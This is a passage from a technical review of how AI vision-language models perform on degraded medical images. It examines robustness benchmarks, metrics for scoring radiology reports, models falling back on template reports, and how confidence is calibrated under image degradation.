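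Cheng and colleagues suggest that cropping removed empty background and helped the model focus on the brain. Enlargement could explain this. If the software cuts 10% from each side of a picture and enlarges the rest to the original size, a tumour becomes 1.25 times as wide and covers about 1.56 times as many of the encoder's patches. Brain tumours in this dataset are also usually large and near the centre, so a weak crop rarely removes them. Cheng and colleagues saw less of this effect in the other modalities.

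On this explanation, the clean images were at a disadvantage because their wide black margins wasted much of the model's resolution. A tester can check this by trimming the margins of the clean scans as well. If Claude's score on them then rises to about 74%, the cropping test measured the benefit of better framing.

GPT-4o's relative gain of 8.9% in tumour detection under a bias field may come from fewer refusals. Cheng and colleagues didn't see this effect on chest X-rays or retinal images. A bias field could also make a tumour easier to see by brightening the area around it, but a randomly placed field should darken tumours about as often. Cheng and colleagues published how they classified every answer, so other researchers can recalculate the accuracy without the refusals.

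The most misleading gain involves BiomedCLIP, which can't refuse to answer. Weak noise raised its accuracy on brain scans from 77.0% to 80.1%, but its sensitivity fell from 95.0% to 78.2%. With 100 tumour images and 100 healthy ones, this means that missed tumours rose from 5 to about 22, while healthy scans correctly classified rose from 59 to about 82.

| BiomedCLIP on 200 brain scans | Clean | Weak noise |
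|---|---|---|
| Tumours missed | 5 | 22 |
| Healthy scans called diseased | 41 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 77.0% | 80.1% |

Noise made the model answer "diseased" less often. That prevented 23 false alarms and caused 17 missed tumours, so accuracy improved slightly. A hospital that used the model to screen for tumours would consider a missed tumour much worse than a false alarm.

Some gains on degraded images are too small to need an explanation. In MedQ-Deg, three of the 40 models scored higher on mildly degraded images than on clean ones: GPT-4.1 by 0.50 points, GPT-4.1-mini by 0.66 and Hulu-Med-14B by 0.16. Liu and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, so some answers would have changed between runs even on the same images. They also removed some degraded images after review, so the two averages don't weight the questions exactly alike. All three models lost 3.5 to 4.7 points at the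 more severe level.

### Which questions lose the most

The same fault can matter for one question and not for another. Liu and colleagues sorted their questions by the skill each requires and found the largest average drop, 4.5 points, for recognising anatomy. The average drop was 3.4 points for questions that mainly involve identifying a disease and 2.2 for those that need longer diagnostic reasoning. Liu and colleagues infer that the loss depends on how much visual detail a question needs.

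Average accuracy on treatment planning questions was only 19.8%, about what guessing among five options would give, so it had almost no room to fall. The paper also describes treatment planning as the most resilient skill because its accuracy fell the least.

Three open-source models scored 0% on the degraded treatment questions, which suggests their answers were unusable, since guessing would probably get some right. The scoring rule may be partly responsible. If a model doesn't answer with a single letter, the software takes the first capital letter in the response. Read literally, this rule would turn "The answer is B" into "T" and mark it wrong. If models write longer answers when an image is poor, the rule could also add to the measured drop.

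### Scores for newer models

These test suites have no scores for the leading models of late 2026. The newest commercial models they include are GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and only MedQ-Deg tested them. The newest model with single-fault scores in RobustMed-Bench is GPT-5-Mini.

In existing tests, newer models weren't consistently more robust. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o lost 7.25 points on severely degraded images, GPT-4.1 lost 4.00, GPT-5 lost 5.97 and GPT-5.1 lost 6.40. GPT-5 still answered more questions correctly on severely degraded images (64.30%) than GPT-4o did (59.73%), because it scored higher on clean images. In RobustMed-Bench, GPT-5-Mini handled both CT faults better than GPT-4o-Mini but lost more to aliasing and banding in MRI. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that a current model no longer has these problems, or that its score will drop by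 the same amount as an older model's.

The large drop reported for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a 2025 model, needs particular caution because the drop was much smaller on a related benchmark. Cui and colleagues report that the model scored 67.0% on clean images and lost 36.1 points under perturbation, while GPT-4o-Mini scored 50.0% and lost about 6. In MedQ-Deg, which draws partly on the same question collection, GPT-4o-Mini lost a similar 5.8 points at the severe level, but Gemini-2.5-Flash lost only 5.4 from a clean score of 67.4%.

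Gemini's 36-point drop is also hard to reconcile with the other results in the MedFM-Robust paper. Cui and colleagues report drops of 36.1 points for Gemini, about 6 for GPT-4o-Mini and 3.1 for MedGemma. Even if the other two models lost nothing, the average drop across all five would be about 9 points, yet the reported drop for the most damaging single faults is only about 8. The figures probably average over different models or severity levels. Stronger perturbations could explain part of Gemini's loss, as could refusals or answers that the software failed to read. A tester should therefore check the model's saved answers before concluding that it is unusually fragile.

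## Whether modality-specific faults do more damage than generic noise

Most scores for individual faults are based on too few questions to show whether scanner faults harm models more than generic corruptions do. Averages over groups of faults draw on more questions, but the two largest comparisons have conflicting results. In MedQ-Deg, artifacts lowered model scores by an average of 5.4 points and noise by 3.2. In MedFM-Robust, ordinary blur harmed question answering the most, and modality-specific faults had only a moderate effect.

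### MedQ-Deg's averages by category

Liu and colleagues drew their questions from three existing collections, GMAI-MMBench, OmniMedVQA and MedXpertQA. According to MedQ-Deg's *Benchmark Construction*, they started with 4,306 clean images. The other 20,588 of the 24,894 multiple-choice question-answer pairs use degraded versions of these images, and about 63% of those 20,588 ask for a diagnosis. The team tested 40 models (nine commercial, 21 general open-source and ten medical), and each model answered every question three times.

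The table gives averages over all 40 models and both severity levels. The clean accuracy is the degraded accuracy plus the drop.

| Category | Degraded samples | Clean | Degraded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | 5,322 | 59.6% | 54.2% | 5.4 |
| Motion | 2,992 | 64.4% | 59.8% | 4.6 |
| Noise | 3,796 | 60.3% | 57.1% | 3.2 |
| Resolution and blur | 6,632 | 62.2% | 59.2% | 3.0 |
| Intensity | 1,846 | 65.5% | 63.5% | 2.0 |

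Artifacts caused the largest average drop in all three groups of models, followed by motion, so a few odd models do not explain the pattern. However, all 40 models answered the same questions, so an unusual set of questions would affect them all.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models don't understand faults that are missing from the ordinary photographs in their training data. The motion result doesn't fit this explanation well. In MedQ-Deg, 2,718 of the 2,992 motion samples are rotated images, and the rest are shifted. Tilted pictures are common in photography, yet motion lowered models' scores nearly as much as artifacts did. Gemini-2.5-Pro lost more to motion (8.0 points) than to artifacts (5.3).

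The motion average is also weak evidence about MRI motion, since rotating a picture adds no ghosts or blur. Liu and colleagues classify motion blur under "resolution and blur", where it makes up 2,820 of the 6,632 samples. The gallery on *MedQ-Deg Benchmark* shows a separate X-ray motion blur in the same category, but the sample counts don't include it.

### What the artifact and noise groups contain

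The artifact group has 2,880 CT samples, 1,960 MRI samples and 482 pathology samples, where the faults are blood cells and dark spots on microscope slides. The pathology samples probably don't explain the group's high average drop. They make up only 9% of the group, so their scores would have to drop by about 27 points on average for the CT and MRI faults to be as mild as noise. If the pathology faults didn't lower scores at all, the average drop for CT and MRI would be 5.9 points.

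Low-dose CT noise, which is modality-specific, makes up 1,116 of the noise group's 3,796 samples. If it lowered scores by 5.4 points, as the artifacts did, Gaussian noise alone would lower them by only 2.3. The category averages could therefore understate the difference between scanner faults and generic noise.

A bigger problem is that the categories contain different questions. Artifacts appear only in CT, MRI and pathology images, while Gaussian noise and rotation appear in all seven modalities, including skin photographs and endoscopy. This is why the clean accuracies in the table differ by up to 6 points. CT and MRI questions may depend more on fine detail, in which case any fault would lower accuracy more on them.

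Comparing two faults on the same questions would remove this problem, because the clean score cancels out. The published data should allow some of these comparisons. Liu and colleagues applied up to three randomly chosen faults to each question, so some CT questions must have both a sparse-view version and a noisy one. But if 11% of answers differ between the two versions, detecting a gap of 2.2 points in one model takes about 1,800 questions. MedQ-Deg has 4,306 questions across all seven modalities, so it probably has too few CT questions with both faults to detect that gap in any single model.

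### "Collapse" and an average drop of 3.6 points

Across the 40 models, mean accuracy falls from 61.5% on clean images to 60.4% at the mild level and 55.7% at the severe level. The model that lost most, Gemma-3-27B, fell from 61.0% to 52.5%. These losses are much smaller than the project summary by Liu and colleagues suggests when it describes a "catastrophic collapse" once the degradation passes a threshold.

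The paper's overall drop of 3.6 points is the unweighted average of the five categories over both severity levels, and weighting them by number of samples gives 3.8. At the severe level, the average model gives about six more wrong answers per hundred questions. If guessing would score 25%, the model loses about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. That loss could matter a great deal in a hospital, but the models keep most of their ability to answer these questions.

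The category averages can't rule out a large drop in performance under one rare fault. Ghosting, for example, accounts for 352 artifact samples, so even a 40-point loss there would add only about 2.6 points to the average loss across all artifact samples.

### Why MedFM-Robust ranks blur first

Cui and colleagues tested LLaVA-Med, MedGemma, MedGemma-1.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 500 samples per task, without training them further for question answering. They don't give a figure for Gaussian noise in this task, so the 8-point drops under blur let us compare scanner faults with blur but not with noise.

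Generic faults were also the most damaging in visual grounding, where the model has to draw a box around a named structure. Compression lowered scores by 32.9 points and Gaussian noise by 32.6. These losses are much larger than those in question answering, partly because a box has to be in the right place to count and partly because Cui and colleagues had fine-tuned the models for this task.

MedFM-Robust's way of matching severity probably makes blur more likely to rank as the worst fault in question answering. It sets severity levels by SSIM, which reacts weakly to blur in images with a lot of black background, so blur has to be stronger to reach the same level as other faults. MedQ-Deg bases its levels on what radiologists could still diagnose.

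The brain slice used earlier to illustrate SSIM, which is 60% air, shows how large this effect can be. Blur barely changes flat black areas, so the air scores about 1. For the whole slice to score 0.75, which is level 3, the tissue has to score 0.375. If blur keeps a fraction r of the brightness variance within a patch, the patch scores about 2r/(1 + r), so a score of 0.375 means that r is about 0.23. The blur has then removed about three quarters of the variance within each patch of tissue. Noise with a standard deviation of only 8 grey levels gave the same slice a score of 0.54, which is level 5, but left the lesion visible.

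At equal SSIM, a model can therefore receive a badly blurred image in one test and a noisy but easily readable one in the other. The imbalance is smaller for images that fill the frame, such as skin photographs. It also can't explain all the results, since noise was among the most damaging faults for grounding at the same SSIM levels.

The modality-specific results are also less certain, because each fault applies only to images of its own modality. If the 500 questions were spread evenly over eight modalities, an X-ray fault would affect about 62 of them. With 11% of answers changing, the standard error of one model's drop in accuracy is about 4 points on 62 questions, compared with 1.5 on 500. A "moderate" effect of X-ray faults could therefore be negligible, as large as the effect of blur, or anywhere in between.

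### The segmentation result

Cui and colleagues also conclude that medical-specific faults are "disproportionately harmful", because these make up nine of the 15 worst faults in segmentation, the task of outlining a structure. They base this on two specialised segmentation models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, which don't answer questions.

Nine of the 15 worst faults are medical-specific, but this is weak evidence that such faults do more damage than generic noise. Medical-specific faults make up 28 of the benchmark's 40 types, or 70%, so a random selection of 15 would contain about ten. If the ranking covers only the 19 types used in the segmentation test, it leaves out just four, and the medical-specific share of those 19 could be anywhere from 47% to 68%. The 60% share among the worst 15 falls within that range.

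The average drops in IoU are better evidence. IoU is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover. The paper reports the drops for 11 combinations of model and tuning method on five datasets. The table shows the drops averaged over the 11 combinations, in points out of 100.

| Dataset | Generic faults | Medical-specific faults | Combinations where medical-specific faults did more harm |
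|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, MRI | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1 of 11 |
| Skin lesions | 3.9 | 3.3 | 6 of 11 |
| Bowel polyps, endoscopy | 4.2 | 3.4 | 1 of 11 |
| Eye, optic disc | 2.9 | 4.6 | 11 of 11 |
| Eye, optic cup | 0.8 | 2.6 | 11 of 11 |

Across all five datasets, generic faults lowered scores by 2.8 points and medical-specific faults by 3.0, which is practically the same. The medical-specific faults did more damage only on the eye images. On brain MRI, generic faults did about twice as much damage. One likely reason is that a bias field leaves edges sharp, and an outlining model depends mostly on edges.

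None of the five datasets contains CT scans or plain X-rays, so Cui and colleagues' list of 15 faults does not cover metal streaks or badly exposed radiographs. The worst faults they name are motion in OCT scans and light reflections. The MRI result suggests that modality-specific faults do not do more damage than generic noise.

### Gemini's 36-point drop

Gemini-2.5-Flash lost 36.1 points in question answering, while the other four models each lost less than 8. In MedQ-Deg, it lost only 0.2 points at the mild level and 1.0 point from blur and low resolution together.

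Gemini had the highest score on clean images, 67.0%, but fell to 30.9% on the perturbed ones. A model that relies more on the image can lose more points when the image is degraded, but that would explain only part of the fall. If Gemini had seen nothing, it could still have guessed from the wording of the questions, presumably about as well as GPT-4o-mini, which scored about 44% on the perturbed images, 13 points higher than Gemini.

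Unusable responses explain the remaining gap more easily. If the perturbations lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy on usable answers by 5 points, to 62%, about half of its responses would have to be refusals, empty or unreadable to the scoring software for its overall accuracy to be 30.9%. The model can reason before it answers, and if that reasoning uses up the length limit, no answer appears. It may also decline to answer when an image is badly blurred, which a hospital might prefer to a guess.

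The captioning results are also weak evidence against a general loss of vision. All the models' captions lost less than 0.02 BLEU, even at high severity, but BLEU can miss a reversed finding, and the captions came from a different image collection. Failed output remains the more likely explanation, but it is unproven because Cui and colleagues do not report on refusals or unreadable answers.

### What MediMeta-C's generic corruptions can show

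MediMeta-C has only generic corruptions, so it can't be used to compare them with modality-specific faults. Imam and colleagues used Gaussian noise, impulse noise (random black and white pixels), motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation to make its 175 degraded test sets.

The main score is the mean corruption error. For each corruption, Imam and colleagues sum a model's error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for CLIP, OpenAI's general contrastive model. They then average these ratios over the seven corruptions and express the result as a percentage. A model that scores 100 makes as many errors as CLIP, and lower is better. The score measures how often a model is wrong on degraded images, not how much the degradation worsened its performance.

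BioMedCLIP's results show how misleading this can be.

| Dataset | Guessing | Clean | Corrupted | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 12.5% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 112.4 |
| Mammograms | 50.0% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 88.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 33.3% | 37.5% | 38.0% | 98.4 |
| Retinal photographs | 50.0% | 20.9% | 21.0% | 372.3 |
| Retinal OCT | 25.0% | 20.7% | 22.1% | 103.7 |

Corruption didn't lower BioMedCLIP's accuracy on retinal photographs at all, despite its very poor score of 372.3. Its clean accuracy of 20.94% means it classified exactly 134 of the 640 photographs correctly, probably all those in the rarer class. BioMedCLIP apparently gave almost every photograph that label, while CLIP gave almost every one the more common label and scored 78.3%. The two models therefore already differed in accuracy on clean images.

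UniMedCLIP, another medical contrastive model, scored 39.57% on clean mammograms and under each of the seven corruptions. It seems to have given every image the same label, so the unchanged score is not evidence of robustness.

Only a model that does well on clean images can show how much damage a corruption does. Imam and colleagues' own adapted model, RobustMedCLIP, classified 60.9% of the clean chest X-rays correctly. Gaussian noise lowered this to 43.0%, while motion blur lowered it only to 59.1% and zoom blur raised it to 63.2%. Noise was far worse than blur on this task, whereas MedFM-Robust's ranking for question answering might suggest the reverse.

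These results apply to clinical faults only where a corruption resembles one, as noise and motion blur do in radiographs. Zoom blur comes from changing a camera's zoom during an exposure, which has no counterpart in a chest X-ray. Imam and colleagues argue that the corruptions are realistic because clean and corrupted images produce different encoder outputs, but any visible change, realistic or not, could cause this difference.

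## How report generation degrades

Unlike a model answering a specific question, a report generator must select which findings to mention, so an image artifact can make it omit a finding, add a false one, reverse one or put one on the wrong side. Very few studies have measured how artifacts affect whole reports, and none appears to have done so for MRI or CT.

### Comparing reports finding by finding

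The test follows the same paired design as question answering, but the tester compares lists of findings instead of single answers:

1. Generate two reports from the clean image and one from the degraded image, with the same prompt.
2. Split these reports and the radiologist's report into single findings, such as "small left effusion" or "no pneumothorax" (no air between the lung and the chest wall).
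3. Match each generated finding to the radiologist's finding about the same structure and abnormality.
4. Label each finding as correct, partly correct, wrong, missed or unsupported.
5. Compare the clean and degraded reports directly, and list every finding that changed.

The second clean report shows how many findings change by chance. Step 5 is needed because the radiologist's report may be incomplete. If the radiologist left out a real nodule that the clean report mentions and the degraded report doesn't, comparing both only with the radiologist's report would make the loss look like an improvement.

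*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) automates steps 2 to 4 with a language model. It treats "moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" as one reversed finding, not as an omission plus an invention. It also grades how urgent each finding is, so a missed collapsed lung counts as a significant error but a reworded benign note doesn't. Radiologists who checked its decisions on 60 studies confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors. They agreed less often with the grading, and kept the "significant" label on only 75 of the 100 errors that had it.

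One of its rules could distort a robustness test by counting any hedge about a radiologist's critical finding as wrong. A model that responds to a noisy scan with "embolism cannot be excluded" is scored the same as one that reverses the finding. Testers should count hedges separately.

Evaluations should report missed and unsupported findings separately, because a rise in one can offset a fall in the other in the total error count. Suppose a model misses 1.2 findings and invents 0.9 per clean image, but misses 1.7 and invents 0.4 per degraded image. The total is 2.1 errors per image in both cases, even though the model overlooks more disease on the degraded images.

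For a smaller test, radiologists can grade the reports. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three thoracic radiologists grade reports from five models and from human colleagues, in random order and without knowing who had written them. A robustness test could mix reports from clean and degraded images in the same way.

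### What the metrics count

Most studies use automatic scores instead. For BLEU, the word-overlap score that also serves for short answers, the usual formula is

BLEU-4 = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the generated report's n-word sequences that occur in the reference, and B is a penalty for short reports. If the generated report has c words and the reference has r, B is exp(1 − r/c) when c is smaller than r, and 1 otherwise. BLEU-1 uses only single words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both reports contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. CIDEr also compares word sequences but gives more weight to rare ones, so a stock phrase such as "the lungs are clear" adds little to the score.

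The other scores are meant to measure clinical content. CheXbert, a text classifier, assigns 14 labels to a chest X-ray report, including pneumothorax, pleural effusion and "no finding". CheXbert F1 combines precision, the share of positive labels in the model's report that are right, with recall, the share of positive labels in the reference report that also appear in the model's. RadGraph marks anatomical terms and observations, labels each observation as present or absent, and links related terms. Its F1 score measures how much these marks and links overlap between two reports.

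GREEN uses a language model to count matched findings and clinically significant errors, then divides the number of matched findings by the total of both counts. Corbière and colleagues tested RadMatch and GREEN on ReXVal, a dataset in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 chest X-ray reports. They compared each metric's scores with the radiologists' counts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. RadMatch reached 0.79 and GREEN 0.63, while the agreement between the radiologists was 0.81.

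### When "no pneumothorax" becomes "pneumothorax"

Suppose the radiologist writes: "The heart size is normal. The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax." The model writes the same report from the clean image, but from the degraded image it changes the last sentence to "There is pneumothorax."

All 17 words of the new report occur in the reference, as do 15 of its 16 two-word sequences, 14 of its 15 three-word sequences and 13 of its 14 four-word sequences. The penalty for being one word shorter than the reference is 0.94, so BLEU-4 is 0.94 · (1 · 15/16 · 14/15 · 13/14)^(1/4), or 0.90.

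A second model's report is entirely correct but worded differently from the reference: "Normal heart size. Clear lungs without effusion or pneumothorax." The table is based on the assumptions that the automatic labels are correct and that RadGraph marks eight terms in the reference.

| Score | One finding reversed | Correct, in other words |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.90 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.97 | 0.37 |
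| RadGraph F1, terms only | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| GREEN | 0.75 | 1 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0 | 1 |
| Significant errors | 1 | 0 |

A doctor who believed the first report might put a tube into a healthy patient's chest, yet BLEU and ROUGE-L score it much higher than the correct one. RadGraph detects the reversal but gives it the same weight as any other term, so the two reports score almost the same. GREEN separates them better, but a single error lowers its score less in a longer report. A report with 19 matched findings and one reversal would score 0.95. The count of significant errors would still be 1, however long the report is.

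CheXbert F1 falls to zero because this report has only one positive label, "no finding", and the model replaces it. The metric misses errors that its 14 labels don't capture. For example, the labels don't change if an artifact makes the model report a left-lung pneumothorax in the right lung.

### Captions in MedFM-Robust

Among test suites that include scanner faults, MedFM-Robust comes closest to measuring report generation. Cui and colleagues had five VLMs caption 500 images from ROCOv2, a collection of radiology images and captions from biomedical papers, without training them for the task. Even at high severity, BLEU fell by less than 0.02, a relative drop of under 7%. MedGemma lost the least, 0.013, and no single fault lowered BLEU by more than 0.025.

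Cui and colleagues suggest that captions rely on "higher-level semantic cues", which low-level corruptions hardly affect. This is plausible for part of a caption, because a model can usually recognise an abdominal CT through blur, and the words for the modality and organ make up a good share of a short caption. Cui and colleagues also suggest that using a model without fine-tuning keeps it stable, but Gemini-2.5-Flash, which was not fine-tuned, lost 36 points in question answering.

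BLEU may be too coarse to show how much the reports degrade. Cui and colleagues don't say which version they used, but if every model lost at least 0.013 and this was less than 7% of its clean score, every clean score was above 0.18. That is high for BLEU-4. *Reason Like a Radiologist* (2025) reports 0.134 on chest X-rays for a model trained to write such reports. The score may therefore be BLEU-1. In a 20-word caption, one wrong word then lowers the score by about 0.05, so an average drop of 0.02 could mean that 40% of the captions lost an important word.

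The captions may also have been generic to begin with. Part of any such score comes from words that would fit almost any image, and *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) measures how large this part can be. Its model wrote reports from a patient's brain scans and previous report, and scored 0.384 on a RadGraph-based measure. One patient's real report scored 0.247 against another patient's, or 64% of the model's score. Giving the model another patient's scans lowered its score by only 0.039. Even a fault that removed all useful information from the scans might therefore lower this model's score by only about a tenth.

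The same control would help decide between the three explanations. Suppose captions for the wrong images score 0.15 in MedFM-Robust and captions for the right ones score 0.19. Only 0.04 of the score would then depend on the image, and a drop of 0.013 would be about a third of that. Cui and colleagues don't report such a control, and they give the drops only in BLEU, although they list ROUGE-L and CIDEr among their metrics. The captioning result is weak evidence of robustness, because a blunt metric and generic wording can explain a small drop even if the model's vision isn't robust.

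### Chest X-rays of poor quality

In *Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on writing whole reports from real images. The images came from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports from a US hospital. A VLM graded them using four general image-quality scores and an exposure value from the image file. The test sets have 1,780 standard images, 515 mildly poor ones and 514 severely poor ones. The table shows three of the models: R2GenGPT (built for radiology reports), Qwen3-VL-8B (a general model, fine-tuned here) and GPT-5.2 (not fine-tuned).

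| Model | Score | Standard | Mildly poor | Severely poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2GenGPT | BLEU-4 | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.095 |
| | CheXbert F1 | 0.275 | 0.291 | 0.275 |
| | RadGraph | 0.279 | 0.255 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | BLEU-4 | 0.061 | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| | CheXbert F1 | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.275 |
| | RadGraph | 0.266 | 0.243 | 0.248 |
| GPT-5.2 | BLEU-4 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| | CheXbert F1 | 0.185 | 0.197 | 0.177 |
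| | RadGraph | 0.180 | 0.167 | 0.162 |

The results in the table are mixed, although Zhu and colleagues describe "severe performance degradation". R2GenGPT lost about a quarter of its BLEU-4 score on poor images, but its CheXbert F1 didn't fall. Its recall rose from 0.254 on standard images to 0.288 on mildly poor and 0.274 on severely poor ones, so the labels don't show that it omitted more findings. RadGraph scores fell for all three models, by 4% to 10% between standard and severely poor images.

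These figures don't isolate the effect of image quality, because the groups contain different patients. The poorer images come from sicker people. Of the severely poor images, 63% show tubes or other devices and 11% have no finding, compared with 51% and 14% of the mildly poor ones. The standard images all come from stationary machines, so comparing them with the others partly compares patients who could go to the X-ray room with patients who couldn't leave their beds.

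F1 also rises when a larger share of patients are sick, even if the model reads the images no better. Suppose a model detects half of all effusions and wrongly reports an effusion in 10% of patients without one. Its F1 is 0.42 if 10% of patients have an effusion and 0.58 if 30% do. The table could therefore hide a real loss from poor image quality.

The quality grades are uncertain too. Zhu and colleagues checked the grader on 100 pairs of X-rays in which staff had repeated a poor image within 30 minutes. The grader rated the first image equal to or lower than the second in 99% of pairs, which counted as a pass, but a grader that gave every image the same grade would pass every time. Zhu and colleagues also report giving the grader the deviation index, but the file tag they name, (0018,1411), holds the exposure index, which means little without the target value.

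The 100 repeated X-rays would make a better test than the groups, because each pair shows the same patient in the same projection, with a real fault in only one image. Zhu and colleagues show how the generated report improved in one example, but they don't report scores for all the pairs.

### Falling back on a normal report

A model that gets little information from an image may write a stock normal report. Some CT models do this even on clean scans. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* that CT-CHAT, a model for chest CT, gave the same normal report for 28.9% of the test scans. The radiologists' most repeated report covered 0.8%. CT-CHAT had a BLEU score of 0.277 but a label-based F1 of 0.189, and it detected 3.5% of the rarest findings. CLarGen, a system by the same researchers that detects findings and then writes the report from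 them, had a lower BLEU score of 0.208 but a higher F1 of 0.486.

Their measures would work well in a robustness test. The simplest is the share of scans that get the most common report. Another is the effective number of two-word phrases, 2^H, where H is the entropy in bits of the phrases across all reports. This number was 2,402 for radiologists' reports and 392 for CT-CHAT's. If the share rises on degraded images and the effective number of phrases falls, the model is probably falling back on a template.

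Total error counts can hide a fault that makes a model ignore the image and write a normal report. As a baseline, Corbière and colleagues scored the same normal report for every patient. On MIMIC-CXR, it averaged 2.53 significant errors per report, compared with 2.08 for the best model, CheXagent-2. If a fault made CheXagent-2 write the normal report for every image, it would add only 0.45 errors per report on average. On CT, 38 of the 41 combinations of model and dataset had significantly more errors than the normal report. A fault that made those models write the normal report would lower their error counts, so bad images would seem to improve their performance.

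GREEN scores can also move in the wrong direction. In *Exploring the Design Space of 3D MLLMs for CT Report Generation* (2025), adding stock sentences describing normal findings to the generated reports raised the average GREEN score from 0.392 to 0.470 but lowered BLEU from 0.264 to 0.207. The added sentences probably matched normal statements in the reference reports, and GREEN counts those matches as correct findings.

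Some models repeat an abnormal finding whatever the scan shows. Merlin, an abdominal CT model, reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the patients whose radiologist had described a prostate. Image artifacts may hardly affect these repeated findings, which barely depend on the image.

As an extreme case, *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) tested chest X-ray models on an entirely black image. RGRG, which describes one body region at a time, still "detected" ten regions and wrote text for all of them, compared with an average of 12.8 on real images. RadCarve, the paper's own system, went from 5.6 pieces of text to one. This test shows whether a model can write a full report without any visual information, but it uses a single image that differs from anything in the training data, so another patient's image is a better control for measuring scores.

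Models can also invent findings. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six VLMs on 856 chest X-rays without added artifacts and found that the most severe inventions occurred on normal images. Combining the models' answers removed up to 84.8% of the invented findings but increased omissions. Longer responses also contained more invented findings. If an artifact makes reports shorter, a tester may see fewer invented findings and more omissions simply because the model writes less.

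### Faults that remain untested

No published study appears to score whole reports generated from MRI scans with motion, ghosting, aliasing or bias fields, or from CT scans with low-dose noise, metal streaks or missing views. In RobustMed-Bench, Xu and colleagues simulate several of these artifacts but score only answers to questions. MedQ-Deg uses multiple-choice questions.

Current models may not yet write MRI reports well enough to test how artifacts degrade them. *PerFact* (2026) tried six medical VLMs on brain MRI without further training, and all did badly. The models built for chest X-rays wrote sentences about the chest. A drop from such a low starting point would mean little, so a tester would first have to fine-tune a model on brain reports.

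The closest evidence on single faults in plain X-ray comes from *MedProbCLIP* (2026), which tested contrastive models that pick the best-matching report from a collection instead of writing one. Gaussian noise did more damage than blur, rotation or changes in brightness and contrast, and even mild noise made all the models substantially worse. This result may not carry over to report generators, which might be just as sensitive to noise but can also write fluent text from partial information.

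Nobody seems to have tested how underexposure, movement, scatter, grid lines and a turned patient each affect whole reports. Zhu and colleagues tested poor images with some of these faults, but they gave one score per quality level rather than one per fault. Chest X-rays are the easiest place to start, because capable report generators already exist and the grain expected at a known exposure can be added to standard MIMIC-CXR images. The 100 repeated X-rays could then show whether real faults cause the same omissions and invented findings as the simulated grain.

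## Model confidence on degraded images

A wrong answer does less harm if the model reports low confidence in it, because the hospital can then pass the case to a doctor. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about degraded images and gets 30 wrong. If 24 of the errors are among its 30 least confident answers and a doctor checks those, only 6 errors remain in the other 70. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the same check will find about 9 errors and leave about 21, even though the drop in accuracy is the same.

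Confidence should be calibrated, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It should also discriminate, meaning that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model that reports 60% confidence every time and is right 60% of the time is well calibrated, but a doctor can't use its confidence to decide which cases to check.

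### Calibration shift in MedQ-Deg

For MedQ-Deg, Liu and colleagues put each question to a model ten times and used the agreement between the answers as its confidence:

1. For each option i, find pᵢ, the share of the ten answers that chose it.
2. Compute the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ. This is 0 if all ten answers agree, and ln K if they spread evenly over the K options.
3. Compute the confidence C = 1 − H/ln K.
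4. Average C over all questions and subtract the accuracy. The result is the calibration shift.

Liu and colleagues interpret a positive shift as overconfidence. All the models had a positive shift at every quality level, and it grew from clean to severely degraded images. On severely degraded images, weaker models tended to have larger shifts than stronger ones. Liu and colleagues call this the "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate it.

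### What ten votes can show

C is not the probability that the answer is right. With four options, it takes these values:

| Votes | Share of the leading answer | Confidence C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 9, 1 | 90% | 0.77 |
| 7, 3 | 70% | 0.56 |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 0.32 |

A model that splits its ten answers evenly between two options gets a higher confidence (C) than one that splits them 7, 1, 1 and 1 among four. If every question gets the second split and the leading answer is right 70% of the time, its vote share matches the accuracy exactly, yet the shift is 0.32 − 0.70 = −0.38, which counts as strong underconfidence. Random guessing among four options would also look underconfident, with an average C of about 0.12 from ten answers and an accuracy of 0.25.

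At the other extreme, ten identical votes show only that the model is consistent, and it may be giving the same answer regardless of the image. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) gave MedGemma a black image with each of 346 questions about skin lesions. Its top answer was option A every time, which was correct in 18.5% of cases.

The shift's increase with severity is also less striking than the name suggests. Average accuracy in MedQ-Deg falls by 5.8 points from clean to severely degraded images, so the average shift would rise by 5.8 points if agreement stayed the same. If agreement fell by 5 points, the shift would still rise by 0.8, even though the models had become noticeably less sure. The definition of the effect even includes models whose confidence falls exactly as much as their accuracy. Similarly, if two models are equally consistent, the less accurate one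 has the larger shift.

In all 40 models, image degradation reduced agreement among repeated answers by less than it reduced accuracy. A hospital therefore can't expect disagreement among a model's answers to rise as fast as its errors. The result doesn't show that models become more confident on degraded images, and the size of the difference between the two drops has no simple interpretation.

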